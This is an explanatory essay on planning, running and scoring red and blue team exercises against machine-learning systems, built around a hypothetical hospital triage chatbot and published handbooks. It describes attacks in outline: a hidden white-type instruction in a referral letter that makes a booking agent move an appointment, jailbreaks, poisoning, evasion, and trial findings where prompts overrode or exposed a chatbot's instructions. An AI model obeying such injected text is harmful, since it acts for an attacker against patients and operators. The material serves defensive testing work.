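# Red and blue team exercises for machine-learning systems: how they are planned, run, scored and kept going

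## What red and blue teams do when the target is a machine-learning system

In a red and blue team exercise, an organisation has one group attack a system it owns while another defends it, to learn where the defences fail before a real attacker does. The attackers, called the red team, may be employees or outsiders, and they may use programs to write and send some of the attacks. The blue team builds, monitors and repairs the system's defences. Armed forces and computer-security departments have run such exercises for decades. Machine-learning systems are a newer target, and they behave differently from ordinary software because developers train them on examples instead of writing out the rules.

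The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines both teams in *Red Team Blue Team Approach*. The red team emulates a potential adversary to show what successful attacks would do and what works for the defenders. The blue team typically has to defend against attacks over a significant period, in conditions like those of real operation. A neutral group, exercise control, helps set the rules and monitors compliance with them. It is usually called the white team in the security trade. According to NIST's *White Team*, it enforces the rules, scores the teams, settles problems, keeps the exercise from disrupting real work and writes up the lessons. Some organisations drop the secrecy between the two sides and use purple teaming. Red and blue work together attack by attack, so that the blue team can adjust an alarm or a filter and the red team can try again at once.

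In ordinary computer security, each team's work is well documented. *From Promise to Peril* (Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) describes the red team's work using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how real intruders operate, from scouting a network to stealing passwords and copying data out. It describes the blue team's work using the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

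A hypothetical hospital uses two machine-learning systems to triage referrals. An urgency classifier reads a patient's record and assigns an urgency class. A language-model chatbot for the booking staff reads referral letters from outside practices and can change appointments itself. This ability to act through tools makes it an agent. A red team might write a letter containing a sentence in white type, invisible on the page, that instructs the chatbot to give this patient the first free slot. Text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions is called a prompt injection, and this one is indirect because it arrives in material the model reads. The blue team would have to keep the chatbot from following the instruction, or notice the unusual booking and correct it.

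### Where the teams come from

The colours come from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace them to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Their history relies partly on popular web articles, so the early dates may be unreliable. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, cite two earlier histories and report that the US military was using the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, when it modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and used blue for the United States.

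Two different traditions grew out of this. In the first, which need not involve computers, a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers and officials to question assumptions and argue the contrary case, following the September 2001 attacks and the intelligence failures in Iraq. The second is technical. Majumdar and colleagues report that the National Security Agency used red teams to assess classified systems in the 1980s, and that organisations hired "tiger teams" for much the same work in the 1990s.

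The terms have never had fully settled meanings. TaoSecurity's blog post *Security Jersey Colors* (2007) equated the red team's attack with what companies called penetration testing. It used "blue team" for people who assess an organisation's weaknesses, but most writers now use the term for the people who defend the organisation. NIST's glossary still lists both meanings. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within a year the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise up to that time. By then, the term "red teaming" had reached many people who knew neither tradition.

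### What there is to attack

The chip maker NVIDIA, whose AI red team includes both security professionals and data scientists, defines a machine-learning system as any system that involves machine learning, including the processes that build the model. For the hospital, this definition covers much more than the chatbot window.

The first part of the target is the training data, here several years of old referrals with the urgency a nurse gave each one. Anyone who can tamper with those records can teach the classifier something false, which is called poisoning. Training turns the data into a model, a very large set of numbers that a program adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. An attacker who cannot change the numbers can still look for inputs the model gets wrong, which is called evasion. The application around the model is ordinary software that assembles the assistant's input, passes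 on its answers and keeps the logs. The tools come next, in this case the functions that create, move and cancel appointments, each with its own permissions. The last part is the people: staff who may trust the assistant too much, and outside practices whose letters reach the model even though the writers never log in.

These parts depend on one another, and NVIDIA warns that compromising one stage of the pipeline probably affects others. In one of its examples, a developer passes a language model's output straight into a Python command that executes whatever text it receives. A prompt injection, which looks like a weakness of the model, can then let an attacker run code on the server.

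### Why the flaws are unlike ordinary bugs

A programmer who learns that the booking form accepts impossible dates can find the line of source code that fails to check them and correct it. If the classifier ranks a certain kind of chest pain too low, there is no such line to correct, because the tendency is spread across the numbers that training produced. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) attributes this difference to two properties of models. They succeed and fail in ways that people do not predict, sometimes because of particular pieces of training data whose effect only appears much later. They are also opaque, so a tester who has found a failure often cannot explain it. The paper also notes that the contrast has limits, since a closed commercial program is opaque to its customers too.

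Outputs also vary between runs. Language models usually pick each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same letter may fool the assistant on one run and fail on the next. If a letter succeeds once in twenty tries on average, and the tries are independent, a red team that sends it ten times will see no success in about 60 per cent of cases (0.95 to the tenth power). A single blocked attack, or a single clean retest after a repair, is therefore weak evidence that the attack doesn't work.

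The repair is seldom complete. Developers can train the assistant to ignore the white-type sentence, but a paraphrase may still work. Sinha and colleagues cite adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that an image classifier mislabels them. They judge that researchers have made little progress on these in over a decade of study. Ordinary computing has a few similar cases. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that routes traffic across the internet is insecure by design but too entrenched to replace. Engineers manage both by blocking known exploits and adding layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues want the same approach for models, with each unpatchable weakness recorded as a class and each working attack as an instance of that class.

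### One weakness, five kinds of test

Suppose the sentence in white type works and the assistant moves the appointment. The kind of test the hospital has ordered determines how much of this anyone finds out.

A vulnerability scan is a program that checks the hospital's servers against a list of known flaws. It may well find an outdated web library, but it will report no flaws in the assistant unless somebody has added instructions hidden in letters to that list.

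A benchmark would come closer to red teaming. Testers give the assistant a fixed set of letters, perhaps five hundred with planted instructions, and count how many it obeys. The count lets the hospital compare two models, or this month's version with last month's. But the test has no booking system, no staff, and no attacker who rewrites a letter after it fails. Much automated red teaming also consists of sending prompts in bulk and counting successes, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that such methods blur the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking.

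In a penetration test, skilled people try to break into a system. NIST's catalogue of security controls, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, describes the testers as duplicating the actions of adversaries within stated limits of time, resources and skill. Here the tester would show that the letter can move an appointment, might discover that the assistant's account can also delete appointments, and would document the steps of the attack.

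An auditor might find the same weakness from the paperwork, probably without ever sending a letter. Auditors compare what the hospital does with what a standard requires, and this one might find that nobody assessed the risk before giving the assistant power over bookings. Feffer and colleagues repeat an older warning that red-teaming "is not an audit", because people who mistake it for one may share less about possible vulnerabilities.

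The exercise also tests the defenders. The red team chooses an attacker with a motive, such as a broker who sells early appointments, and sends his letters into a copy of the system over two weeks. The exercise then shows whether anyone notices the pattern, and whether the blue team can find every letter involved, reverse the bookings and switch off the assistant's access without halting triage. The same NIST catalogue, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises*, describes red team exercises as extending penetration testing by examining an organisation's posture and its capability to mount an effective defence.

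If the broker fails, the hospital's system may still have weaknesses. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none.

### The dispute over the name

A 2023 US executive order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues called this definition "strikingly vague". They compared six published cases and found no agreement on aims, team members, access or reporting. They argued that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a show of protection that mainly reassures regulators.

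In the narrowest use of the term, a red team is a group of testers who prompt a generative model until it produces something it should not. CSET reports that many people now understand the term this way. A prompt that gets the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse is called a jailbreak. There are decent reasons for testing this way. Testers have limited time, and a developer with thousands of customers cannot rebuild each customer's system, whereas a fault in the shared model concerns all of them. Some outputs, such as instructions for a poison, are also dangerous wherever they appear.

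At the hospital, though, a team of this kind would spend its time trying to make the assistant recommend lethal doses. It might never test the letters or the booking permissions, and it would have no reason to look at the urgency classifier, which produces no text. CSET notes that discussions of red-teaming often leave out specialised models. Coverage is uneven even among harmful outputs. Feffer and colleagues describe testers under time limits who kept returning to one risk area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) similarly criticises current practice for favouring risks that are easy to measure, suit regulators or have already caused a public controversy.

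Majumdar and colleagues want to return to the Fort Leavenworth tradition and treat red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking. They argue that testing a finished product comes too late, since many failures stem from decisions made before anyone writes code. They keep model testing as a "micro" level and add a "macro" level with seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the hospital's red team would ask whether triage needs machine learning at all. During maintenance, it would ask whether anyone would notice the classifier slowly getting worse, and at retirement, it would ask what would happen to the stored letters.

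These are good questions, but they may not all belong to red teaming. A hospital that treated them all as red teaming would struggle to distinguish it from a design review or a risk assessment, and might spend its budget on meetings before anyone tested the system with a hostile letter. Majumdar and colleagues report no trial of their scheme. They also admit that it would be hard to coordinate, that the tools for it do not yet exist, and that computer security methods may not carry over to systems that behave probabilistically.

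Sinha and colleagues treat AI red-teaming as a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red-teaming, because attackers go for the weakest link, whether it is a model or a password. Computer security already has much that AI red teams mostly lack, including written rules of engagement (the limits on targets, methods, times and data), explicit threat models (statements of who might attack, with what aims, access and knowledge), established ways to disclose a flaw, and maintained tools. The evidence is a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. All of the AI papers recorded a team exploiting an AI component, while none of the cyber papers did. But none of the AI papers reported the preparatory stages, such as agreeing the terms of the engagement or scanning the target. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do in private, but the gap matches a complaint in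 *AI Integrity* (2026) that traditional red teams typically lack expertise in attacking models, while the specialists who have it may lack the operational skill of a state's hackers.

Opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that computer security practices would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. Some want separate centres for disclosing AI flaws. Sinha and colleagues answer that AI systems have the same kinds of vulnerabilities as other software, even if the systems themselves are different, and that components that are safe alone can still combine into an unsafe system. The second point seems stronger to me. In the hospital, for example, an assistant that reads letters and a tool that moves appointments may each work as intended until someone connects them.

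Both papers want teams to examine whole systems, but they disagree about how central the adversary should be. Majumdar and colleagues complain that security people have "coopted" red teaming as a strictly adversarial exercise, while Sinha and colleagues consider emulating adversaries its defining feature. Suppose the urgency classifier ranks patients too low when their notes are in poor English. No attacker is involved, so a team that imitates attackers would find this only if the hospital had put such harms in scope. Sinha and colleagues do allow for that, with outside experts to help. By contrast, the white-type letter is an attack. A committee reviewing the design might foresee it, but only someone playing the broker would rewrite the letter after ten failures.

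Staff at Google and DeepMind have divided the work in a way that partly eases the quarrel. In *AI red teaming tradecraft*, Brunner, Fabian and colleagues call individual attacks on a model, such as prompting it for toxic text, "adversarial testing", and reserve "red teaming" for end-to-end scenarios with a particular attacker, goal and set of capabilities. They think a classic red team may be enough for a product that merely exposes a model through a programming interface. If machine learning is built into the product, as it is in the hospital's, they call for classic red teaming, machine-learning red teaming and adversarial testing together.

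The choice of meaning affects results because it shapes the instructions that testers receive. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and then ran 22,500 attacks on five models, changing only the instructions to the attacker. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. The attackers were language models, so the size of the effect on human teams is still unknown. Still, if a hospital orders "AI red teaming" without saying whether to examine the assistant's answers, the letters and bookings, or the decision to automate triage at all, it leaves that choice to whoever writes the instructions.

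## What the published handbooks cover

A hospital that orders an exercise can base those instructions on handbooks that several organisations have published. One of the fullest is the *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) from the Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body. According to the institute's page on the guide, the first version came out in September 2024, and version 1.10 followed in March 2025 after staff had tried the method on a real system. More revisions will follow as the technology changes.

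The institute wrote the guide for companies that develop or provide AI systems, especially the managers who run a system and the executives who answer for it. Organisations that buy such systems, as the hospital probably does, can use it too. The guide covers systems that contain a large language model, so it applies to the booking assistant but mostly not to the urgency classifier. However, a short chapter describes five attacks that predate the spread of language models: poisoning, evasion, and three in which an attacker queries a model to copy it, to find out whether a particular record was in its training data, or to reconstruct that data. The institute warns that some of these attacks are still untried against language-model systems.

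### The fifteen steps of the Japanese guide

The guide divides an exercise into three processes: preparing, attacking, and reporting and repair. Each has five steps.

Preparation starts when the system's manager, or the security or computing department, writes a proposal for senior management to decide on (step 1). The manager then finds money, people and tools, and hires an outside firm if the organisation lacks the skills (step 2). The red team draws up a plan that covers how the system is built, what defences it has, how much the testers will know and where they will attack (step 3). The team obtains accounts, keys and logs, and warns anyone whose own systems might be harmed (step 4). Everyone then agrees whom to call if something breaks, and when to stop (step 5).

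In step 6, the red team and people who know the field write risk scenarios, each naming a weak spot and the harm that could follow. For health care, the institute suggests including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and lawyers. The scenarios have to address seven concerns: toxic output, misinformation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security and robustness. In step 7, the red team turns each risk into attack scenarios, which specify where the attacker gets in and what he does there. For the hospital, a risk scenario might be that an outside letter changes a booking. The attack scenarios would then check whether the sentence in white type gets past the filters in front of the model, whether the model follows it, and whether the booking tool carries out the order.

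Step 8 is the attack, which has three stages. Testers first send a large number of ready-made prompts to the model alone, then adapt the ones that worked, and finally attack the whole system. The institute chose this order for efficiency, since many attack scenarios begin the same way, such as by getting the model to ignore its standing instructions. The testers keep records throughout (step 9). Afterwards they announce that the attacks are over, and ask for the temporary accounts to be closed and any relaxed defences restored (step 10).

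The last process starts with an analysis of the results (step 11). The red team then writes a report, and the system's manager and other departments check it for factual errors (step 12). The manager uses it to write a final report on what the findings mean for the organisation (step 13). A repair plan follows, and the red team dissolves once senior management has approved the plan (step 14). The manager then tracks the repairs until they are finished, with a new round of attacks if necessary (step 15).

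Splitting the report in two helps because attackers are seldom the best judges of how much a wrong booking harms a clinic. The drawback is that the system's manager writes the report that executives read, even though the institute requires the attackers to be independent of that manager. A hospital could avoid this by sending its executives both reports.

### What happened when the institute tried it

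In its annex to the guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute says it ran a trial because the attacking steps demand the most expertise. The target was a chatbot for employees. When someone asks a question, the chatbot searches internal documents and passes the results to a language model along with the question, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. The hospital's assistant also works from text that other people wrote, so the comparison is fairly close.

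The trial's final report is a Japanese supplement to the guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2025). The team wrote seven risk scenarios, including malicious prompts, contaminated documents, overload attacks and garbled input. It derived 21 attack scenarios and 70 detailed procedures from them. It sent about 10,000 ready-made prompts to the model alone. It ran 61 of the prepared procedures against the whole system, plus 12 it had revised as it went and 27 that were largely new.

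Seven of these hundred procedures succeeded or may have succeeded: four prepared, one revised and two new. The three groups had nearly the same success rate, and the numbers are too small to show whether improvising works better than following a script. The seven results revealed three weaknesses: users could override the chatbot's standing instructions, the system did not filter out confidential documents, and the chatbot might reveal its standing instructions. Improvising did help, because only a new procedure turned up the last of these.

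The Japan AI Safety Institute rated the first two weaknesses as medium risks and the possible leak as a low risk. It judged the system robust overall and saw no need for urgent repairs.

The trial shows that a team can carry out the steps on a real system, but its figures can't show how many weaknesses the method would find in a system where nobody had planted any. To help attacks succeed, the institute deliberately assumed before the test that somebody had uploaded a confidential document by mistake and that an attacker had added a contaminated one. Three of the seven successes involved finding confidential documents. The team also didn't always confirm that an attack had worked. The institute presents the trial as an illustration and doesn't claim that the scenarios were complete.

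Two of the team's decisions also look doubtful. The team dropped one of the seven risk scenarios, in which users read documents they have no right to see. In the annex's worksheet, it rated that attack as hard to carry out because the environment did not manage access rights. But an attacker in such a system has no permissions to bypass, because every user can read everything. During the trial, the team later found confidential documents that any user could read.

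The rating for overriding the chatbot's instructions is also doubtful. The institute's example scale adds one to three points for damage to one to three points for how easy the attack is. This attack got three points for its worst consequences but only one for ease, and the total of four made it a medium risk. One point for ease is meant for attacks that need advanced expertise, new methods, detailed knowledge of the system or special privileges, yet one of the successful prompts simply claimed to be part of an official security audit. Two points for ease would have raised the total to five, a high risk that requires action in the current system.

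The medium rating wouldn't apply to the hospital's assistant in any case. Employees check the rated chatbot's text before a customer sees it, and no other system acts on its output. The institute notes that the risks could grow if either of these things changed. Both are different at the hospital, where the assistant can move an appointment before anyone has read its answer.

### OWASP's guides and lists

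The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance. In January 2025 it announced its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* for security staff, engineers, red teamers and risk managers, among others (OWASP, 2025). The guide has a quick-start chapter for newcomers and advice on bringing security, machine-learning and legal staff into one team. OWASP tells readers to choose threats based on how they use the system, such as prompt injection for a public chatbot or data leakage for a system that handles sensitive intellectual property.

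The Japanese guide follows the order in which people do the work, while the OWASP guide is organised by the part of the system under test, in four phases: model, implementation, system and runtime. In the hospital, the model phase would test the language model behind the assistant, and the implementation phase would test the filters and the code that feeds letters to it. The system phase would extend to the servers, the booking database and the assistant's permissions. In the runtime phase, testers would watch how staff, letters and the assistant interact on an ordinary working day. The OWASP guide has a checklist for each phase and a separate passage on the risks of multi-agent systems. Both guides are about generative AI, so a hospital that relied on either would still need another method for its classifier.

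The two guides complement each other quite well. A hospital could take its schedule and division of labour from the Japanese guide, then use OWASP's four phases to check that the plan from step 3 covers every layer.

OWASP published a second handbook, the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, in mid-2026. It sets out an eight-phase method for evaluating the security, safety and robustness of generative systems. OWASP's project page, *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, lists the manual as version 1.0, but the text may still change. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, announced the same version on 1 July as open for public comment, though OWASP's page does not mention a consultation. A hospital that adopts the manual should record the version and date it worked from.

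The same page gives criteria for judging companies that sell AI red teaming services or tools. These would help with step 2 of the Japanese guide, where the institute recommends a reliable outside firm and a contract covering confidentiality, subcontracting and liability, but says little about how to judge a firm's skill.

OWASP is better known for its Top 10 lists of security weaknesses. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends the list for language-model applications as a source of scenarios, and the institute's own testers were to consult it when looking for weak spots. OWASP (2026) has since released the 2026 list, so a team following the Japanese guide should check that it is using the new edition.

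For the urgency classifier, the better starting point may be the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, which sorts the main threats by type of AI. Its general approach is to set the aims and scope, understand the system, identify threats, write attack scenarios, run the tests and then assess the risks. The Japanese guide follows almost the same order. This agreement is only weak evidence that the order is right, because the people who write these handbooks read one another's work and share a background in computer security.

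### Agents, attack catalogues and formal standards

The hospital's assistant can take actions, so it needs tests that a chatbot does not. A tester has to find out which actions it can take, whose authority it uses and whether anyone can undo the result. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the OWASP AI Exchange have produced a red teaming guide for agents, and the Exchange refers readers to it on its testing page. The general handbooks also address the problem. In one of the Japanese guide's worked examples, a language model writes commands that another program executes, and testers have to trace the damage into that program. But a team concerned mainly with the booking tool would do well to start with the agent guide.

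MITRE, which maintains the ATT&CK catalogue of intruders' methods, also maintains a similar catalogue of attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends ATLAS for keeping up with new attacks, alongside two public collections of AI incidents. Such a catalogue helps at steps 6 and 7, when the red team needs ideas and a common vocabulary. It doesn't cover which of the techniques matter for the hospital's referral letters, who should approve the exercise or when to stop it.

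The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are still drafting two relevant parts of their 42119 series on testing AI: 42119-7, on red teaming, and 42119-8, on generative systems. A hospital that cited either part in a contract today would tie its supplier to a text that can still change.

### How much room defence gets

The table sets the two handbooks with the clearest structure side by side, and adds what the Japanese trial did on each topic.

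| Topic | Japan AI Safety Institute, guide | Japan AI Safety Institute, trial | OWASP, Guide of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Step 3: components, testers' knowledge, test environment | One staff chatbot with document search | A chapter on scope, and four phases |
| Threat model | Steps 6 and 7: risks, then the attacker's route | 7 risk scenarios, 21 attack scenarios | A chapter on threat modelling |
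| Attack catalogue | A chapter on typical attacks, with references to ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 | About 10,000 ready-made prompts | A chapter on risks |
| Scoring | Likelihood and damage, with an example scale in the annex | Two medium risks, one low | Advice on using the results of model evaluation |
| Repair | Steps 14 and 15 | Proposed repairs, no retest in the final report | Not one of the four phases |
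| Blue-team detection | One item in the report of step 12 | Absent from the final report | Incident response, among the best practices |
| Continuous testing | Repeats at intervals or after changes | An intention to test again | Continuous monitoring, among the techniques |

The Japanese guide, at least, gives much less room to defence than to attack. The chapters on attack methods and on planning and conducting attacks fill 27 of its 67 pages, while reporting, repair and follow-up together fill four. The page count exaggerates the gap a little, since the chapter on attack methods also gives countermeasures for most of them, but the treatment of defences is still thin. The guide lists typical defences, such as filters before and after the model, twice in nearly the same words, once as information for the attackers to collect and once as ideas for repairs.

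The guide also has no blue team. It assigns tasks to the system's manager and to the security, computing and risk departments, but none of them is responsible for detecting the red team's attacks as they happen. At step 4, the Japan AI Safety Institute allows the attackers to ask for alerts to be suppressed, or for their activity to be left out of monitoring, because the attacks may flood the logs. At step 12, it asks for the report to record whether the operators could detect a successful attack. A hospital that had switched off its alerts at step 4 would have no results to report on this. To find out whether anyone would notice the broker's letters, it has to leave the alerts on for at least part of the exercise and accept the extra alerts and log entries.

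The institute's final report does not record whether anyone noticed the seven successful attacks, and it mentions constant monitoring only as something to consider later. Its form for repairs has one row for technical changes and one for changes in how people work, but the second row is empty for two of the three weaknesses. Defenders who need more have to look elsewhere, for instance in the incident response framework of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group.

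### What rests on evidence and what on judgement

The handbooks are best supported when they describe attacks. The Japanese guide illustrates evasion with two well-known cases from published studies: an altered picture of a panda that a model classified as a gibbon, and road signs that a model misread. It also warns, with equally good support, that an attack that fails once may succeed later.

In its guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute tells teams to decide in advance what counts as a success and how many times to repeat each attack, but it does not suggest a number. It recommends new exercises after an update, a change in the standing instructions or a shift in the data, and otherwise "periodically". Organisations may replace its example risk scale with their own. The institute based the guide on Japanese and foreign studies and on precedents, and a later trial added one worked case. The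 advice is the considered judgement of practitioners and may well be sound, but the institute did not compare a team that followed the fifteen steps with one that did not.

Such a comparison would be fairly easy to set up. Someone outside both teams could plant a dozen weaknesses in two copies of the same system, give the handbook to only one team, and count how many weaknesses each team finds in two weeks. The trial already had planted documents, but it lacked a second team and a target whose weaknesses the organisers had hidden from the testers.

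## Planning an exercise: aims, threat model, teams and rules

The handbooks leave most planning decisions to the organisation that orders the exercise, and those decisions depend on how its system works. The hospital receives about 300 referral letters each working day. Software extracts the text of each letter and adds it to the patient's record, and the urgency classifier assigns the patient to one of four classes. The booking assistant then acts on the letter and the class, and eight clerks handle whatever it can't settle. A contractor built the classifier from the hospital's old referrals and retrains it every three months. The booking assistant runs on a language model that another company hosts, so the hospital can send text to the model but can't inspect the model itself.

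### The question and the boundary

No exercise can show that the system is safe, so the hospital's managers need narrower questions, such as whether an outsider can get a patient an earlier appointment than the triage rules allow, and whether staff would notice within a day.

Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator, distinguishes open-ended aims from targeted ones. Testers with an open-ended aim explore a system for unexpected risks, while those with a targeted aim look for a harm that the organisation has picked from its risk assessment, users' complaints or the law. Results from targeted testing are easier to score, but the testers will mostly find harms that somebody had already thought of. The hospital could spend most of its time on the question about appointments and keep two days for exploring.

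Microsoft's AI red team chooses a target by starting from a possible real-world harm and working backwards to the routes an attacker could take (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). At the hospital, the harms might be that an urgent patient waits too long or that a stranger reads a patient's record. The team also considers what the model can do. A small model may not understand instructions in base64, a way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits, so testing it with encoded attacks would probably waste time.

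If the aim is vague, the system's owner can later dismiss a finding as unrealistic. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to act on a weakness that appears only after a long exchange, for example more than 20 turns, because ordinary users don't behave like that. A broker with money at stake might, so if the hospital cares about persistent attackers, it should say so at the start.

The boundary determines which parts the red team may attack. If the hospital restricts the team to the language model, the exercise will miss attacks that combine several parts. In one Microsoft operation, testers wrote prompt injections in a language with little training text and used them to identify internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to copy private user data out of the system. In another operation,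 the weakness was in an outdated video-processing library rather than in the model.

Leaving out the software that extracts the letters' text would also distort the hospital's results, because testers would have to paste their letters straight into the assistant. A sentence in white type might then work in the test, even though the real software would miss it if it reads a scanned image of the page. But a boundary that is too wide costs money and may include computers that belong to someone else. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that the licence for a commercial model may limit the number of queries, and tells teams to avoid attacks that overload such a service.

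### Describing the attackers

Nobody can test everything, so the hospital has to choose particular attackers. Microsoft's scheme for describing an attack can supply the threat models that Sinha and colleagues find lacking in AI red teaming. The table applies the scheme's five parts to an example from Bullwinkel and colleagues and to the hospital.

| Part | Microsoft's example | The hospital |
|---|---|---|
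| System | An assistant that summarises a user's emails | The booking assistant and its tools |
| Actor | A scammer | A broker who sells early appointments |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | An email with a hidden instruction to show a malicious link | A letter with an instruction in white type to give the patient the first free slot |
| Weakness | The model struggles to tell system instructions from user data | The same, and the booking tool acts without anyone's approval |
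| Impact | Stolen data or malicious software, depending on the link | Another patient loses the slot and waits longer |

In the third row, a tactic is a stage of the attack, such as scouting, and a technique is the method used for that stage. The procedure lists the steps precisely enough for someone else to repeat them. It is useful to separate weakness from impact because one weakness can have several impacts and may need more than one repair. Here the hospital could try to make the model ignore instructions in letters, require a clerk to approve each change, or do both.

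The actor can be an ordinary user with no hostile intent. In one operation, Microsoft's testers played chatbot users in distress. In another, they tested an image generator for gender bias by asking for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without stating a gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker forces it. The hospital can therefore include a doctor who writes referral notes in poor English as an actor.

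The scheme draws on more than 80 operations up to October 2024, though Bullwinkel and colleagues report no comparison with other schemes. None of its five parts records how much the attacker knows, how many attempts he gets or whether the defenders noticed him, so the hospital has to add these itself.

*GPT-Red* (2026), a paper on training a model to attack other models, sets precise limits on its attacker. The attacker may alter one tool response, such as a single search result, or a few unprivileged files, and it can query the target only a limited number of times. The researchers usually insert each attack at a fixed place, which rules out invalid attacks. They call this attacker realistic, but it sometimes sees everything the target did after an attack, and often the probabilities the target gave to its words as well. The hospital's broker would see only whether the appointment moved.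 A successful attack by this better-informed attacker would show that a weakness exists, but it would be weaker evidence that the broker could find it.

### How much access to give the red team

An outside user starts with no inside knowledge, which testers call black-box access. With white-box access, the team has the design documents and perhaps the model itself. Grey-box access lies between the two, and an insider such as a clerk would usually have it, with a login and a good idea of how the system behaves.

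Black-box testing comes closest to what the broker would experience, but the team may spend days discovering what the system's owner could explain in an hour. If the team fails, it may be because it knew too little rather than because the defence is good. White-box testing goes deeper for the same money, since testers can tailor their attacks to the filters and standing instructions they know about. But if the report doesn't say that an attack needed the classifier's internal numbers, managers may pay to stop something the broker could never do.

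How much testers can see may depend partly on who supplied each component. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, black-box testing is basically the only option for a commercial model, while an organisation can let testers examine the internals of parts it built itself. The institute therefore recommends choosing the type of test for each component. At the hospital, testers cannot examine the language model's internals, but the contractor can give them the classifier and its training records.

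*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that the requirements for a red team, including its expertise, size, time and initial access, should match the attacker it imitates. Testers imitating a highly resourced state would get insider passwords, entry to the building, full knowledge of the system and the network access that a flaw unknown to the software's maker would provide. A hospital needs much less, but it can apply the same principle by giving the testers who play the broker a supply of letters and the tester who plays the clerk a clerk's login.

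### The budget and the definition of success

Ofcom estimated that a hypothetical exercise in which a social media service tests a new chatbot for eating-disorder content would take 143 person-days. Planning would take 43 of them, running the attacks 55, and analysis and the report 45. The estimate is for a first exercise and excludes computing and repairs. Real exercises vary widely in size. Ofcom reports that OpenAI had 50 experts spend 10 to 40 hours each on GPT-4, while Anthropic employed 324 crowdworkers over eight months. A hospital that sets aside staff time only for the attacks will probably not have enough time to read the logs.

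Planners also need to budget the number of attempts. A letter that works once in twenty tries on average must be sent 59 times for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. With a fixed budget, more repeats mean fewer different letters. A sensible compromise is to try many letters a few times each and repeat only the promising ones, although this will miss some letters that work rarely.

The hospital also has to define success before the attacks begin. The Japan AI Safety Institute lets teams choose between pointing out that an attack is possible, gathering evidence that it is likely to work, and confirming that it works. Ofcom advises evaluators to define the harm with examples and to set a threshold above which they will call the model unsafe. Without such a definition, the red team may count every letter that makes the assistant offer an early slot, while the system's owner counts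 only confirmed bookings, and they will argue about what counts as success after seeing the results.

### Who does what, and what gets in the way

The attack planner, who should be independent of the system's manager, writes the scenarios and leads the attacks. A domain expert, here a triage nurse, judges which mistakes would hurt a patient. Microsoft's red team relies on such experts because language models are less reliable judges in specialised fields like medicine. The system owner supplies diagrams and accounts and is responsible for fixing problems. Microsoft divides the work in the same way: the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams fix them. Exercise control is in charge of the rules and can halt the attacks.

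In practice, organisations often don't separate attackers from defenders. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who attacked generative AI systems or worked closely with people who did. In several organisations, the same people or units did both jobs. One interviewee designed and ran attacks, then suggested improvements. Another's team monitored an app, attacked parts of it and worked out where and how to fix them. Ren and colleagues attribute this overlap to scarce resources, pressure for efficiency and the constant need to adapt. Combining the roles saves time, but one interviewee thought that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model look for the bugs they would expect from that training and become less creative.

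Timing was another obstacle. Eleven interviewees said red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it began just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive rework. One interviewee recalled his boss hinting on the fifth day of testing that the blue team should win, to avoid trouble later. Another interviewee's team broke into a weather-forecasting system and produced fake disaster warnings. The managers first considered using these for publicity, then angrily ordered the attacks to stop. In a government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers.

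Some organisations tested only what a regulator might check. An outside expert described working through a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online shop said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is. Ren and colleagues found participants through social networks and other interviewees, more than half had under a year's experience, and five were university researchers. The study also didn't measure whether independent teams found more weaknesses. Still, it is easy to imagine the pressure the interviewees describe at a hospital that has already announced its new booking system. A simple precaution is to let the system owner request a halt to the exercise but give only exercise control the power to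 order one.

### How instructions shape the findings

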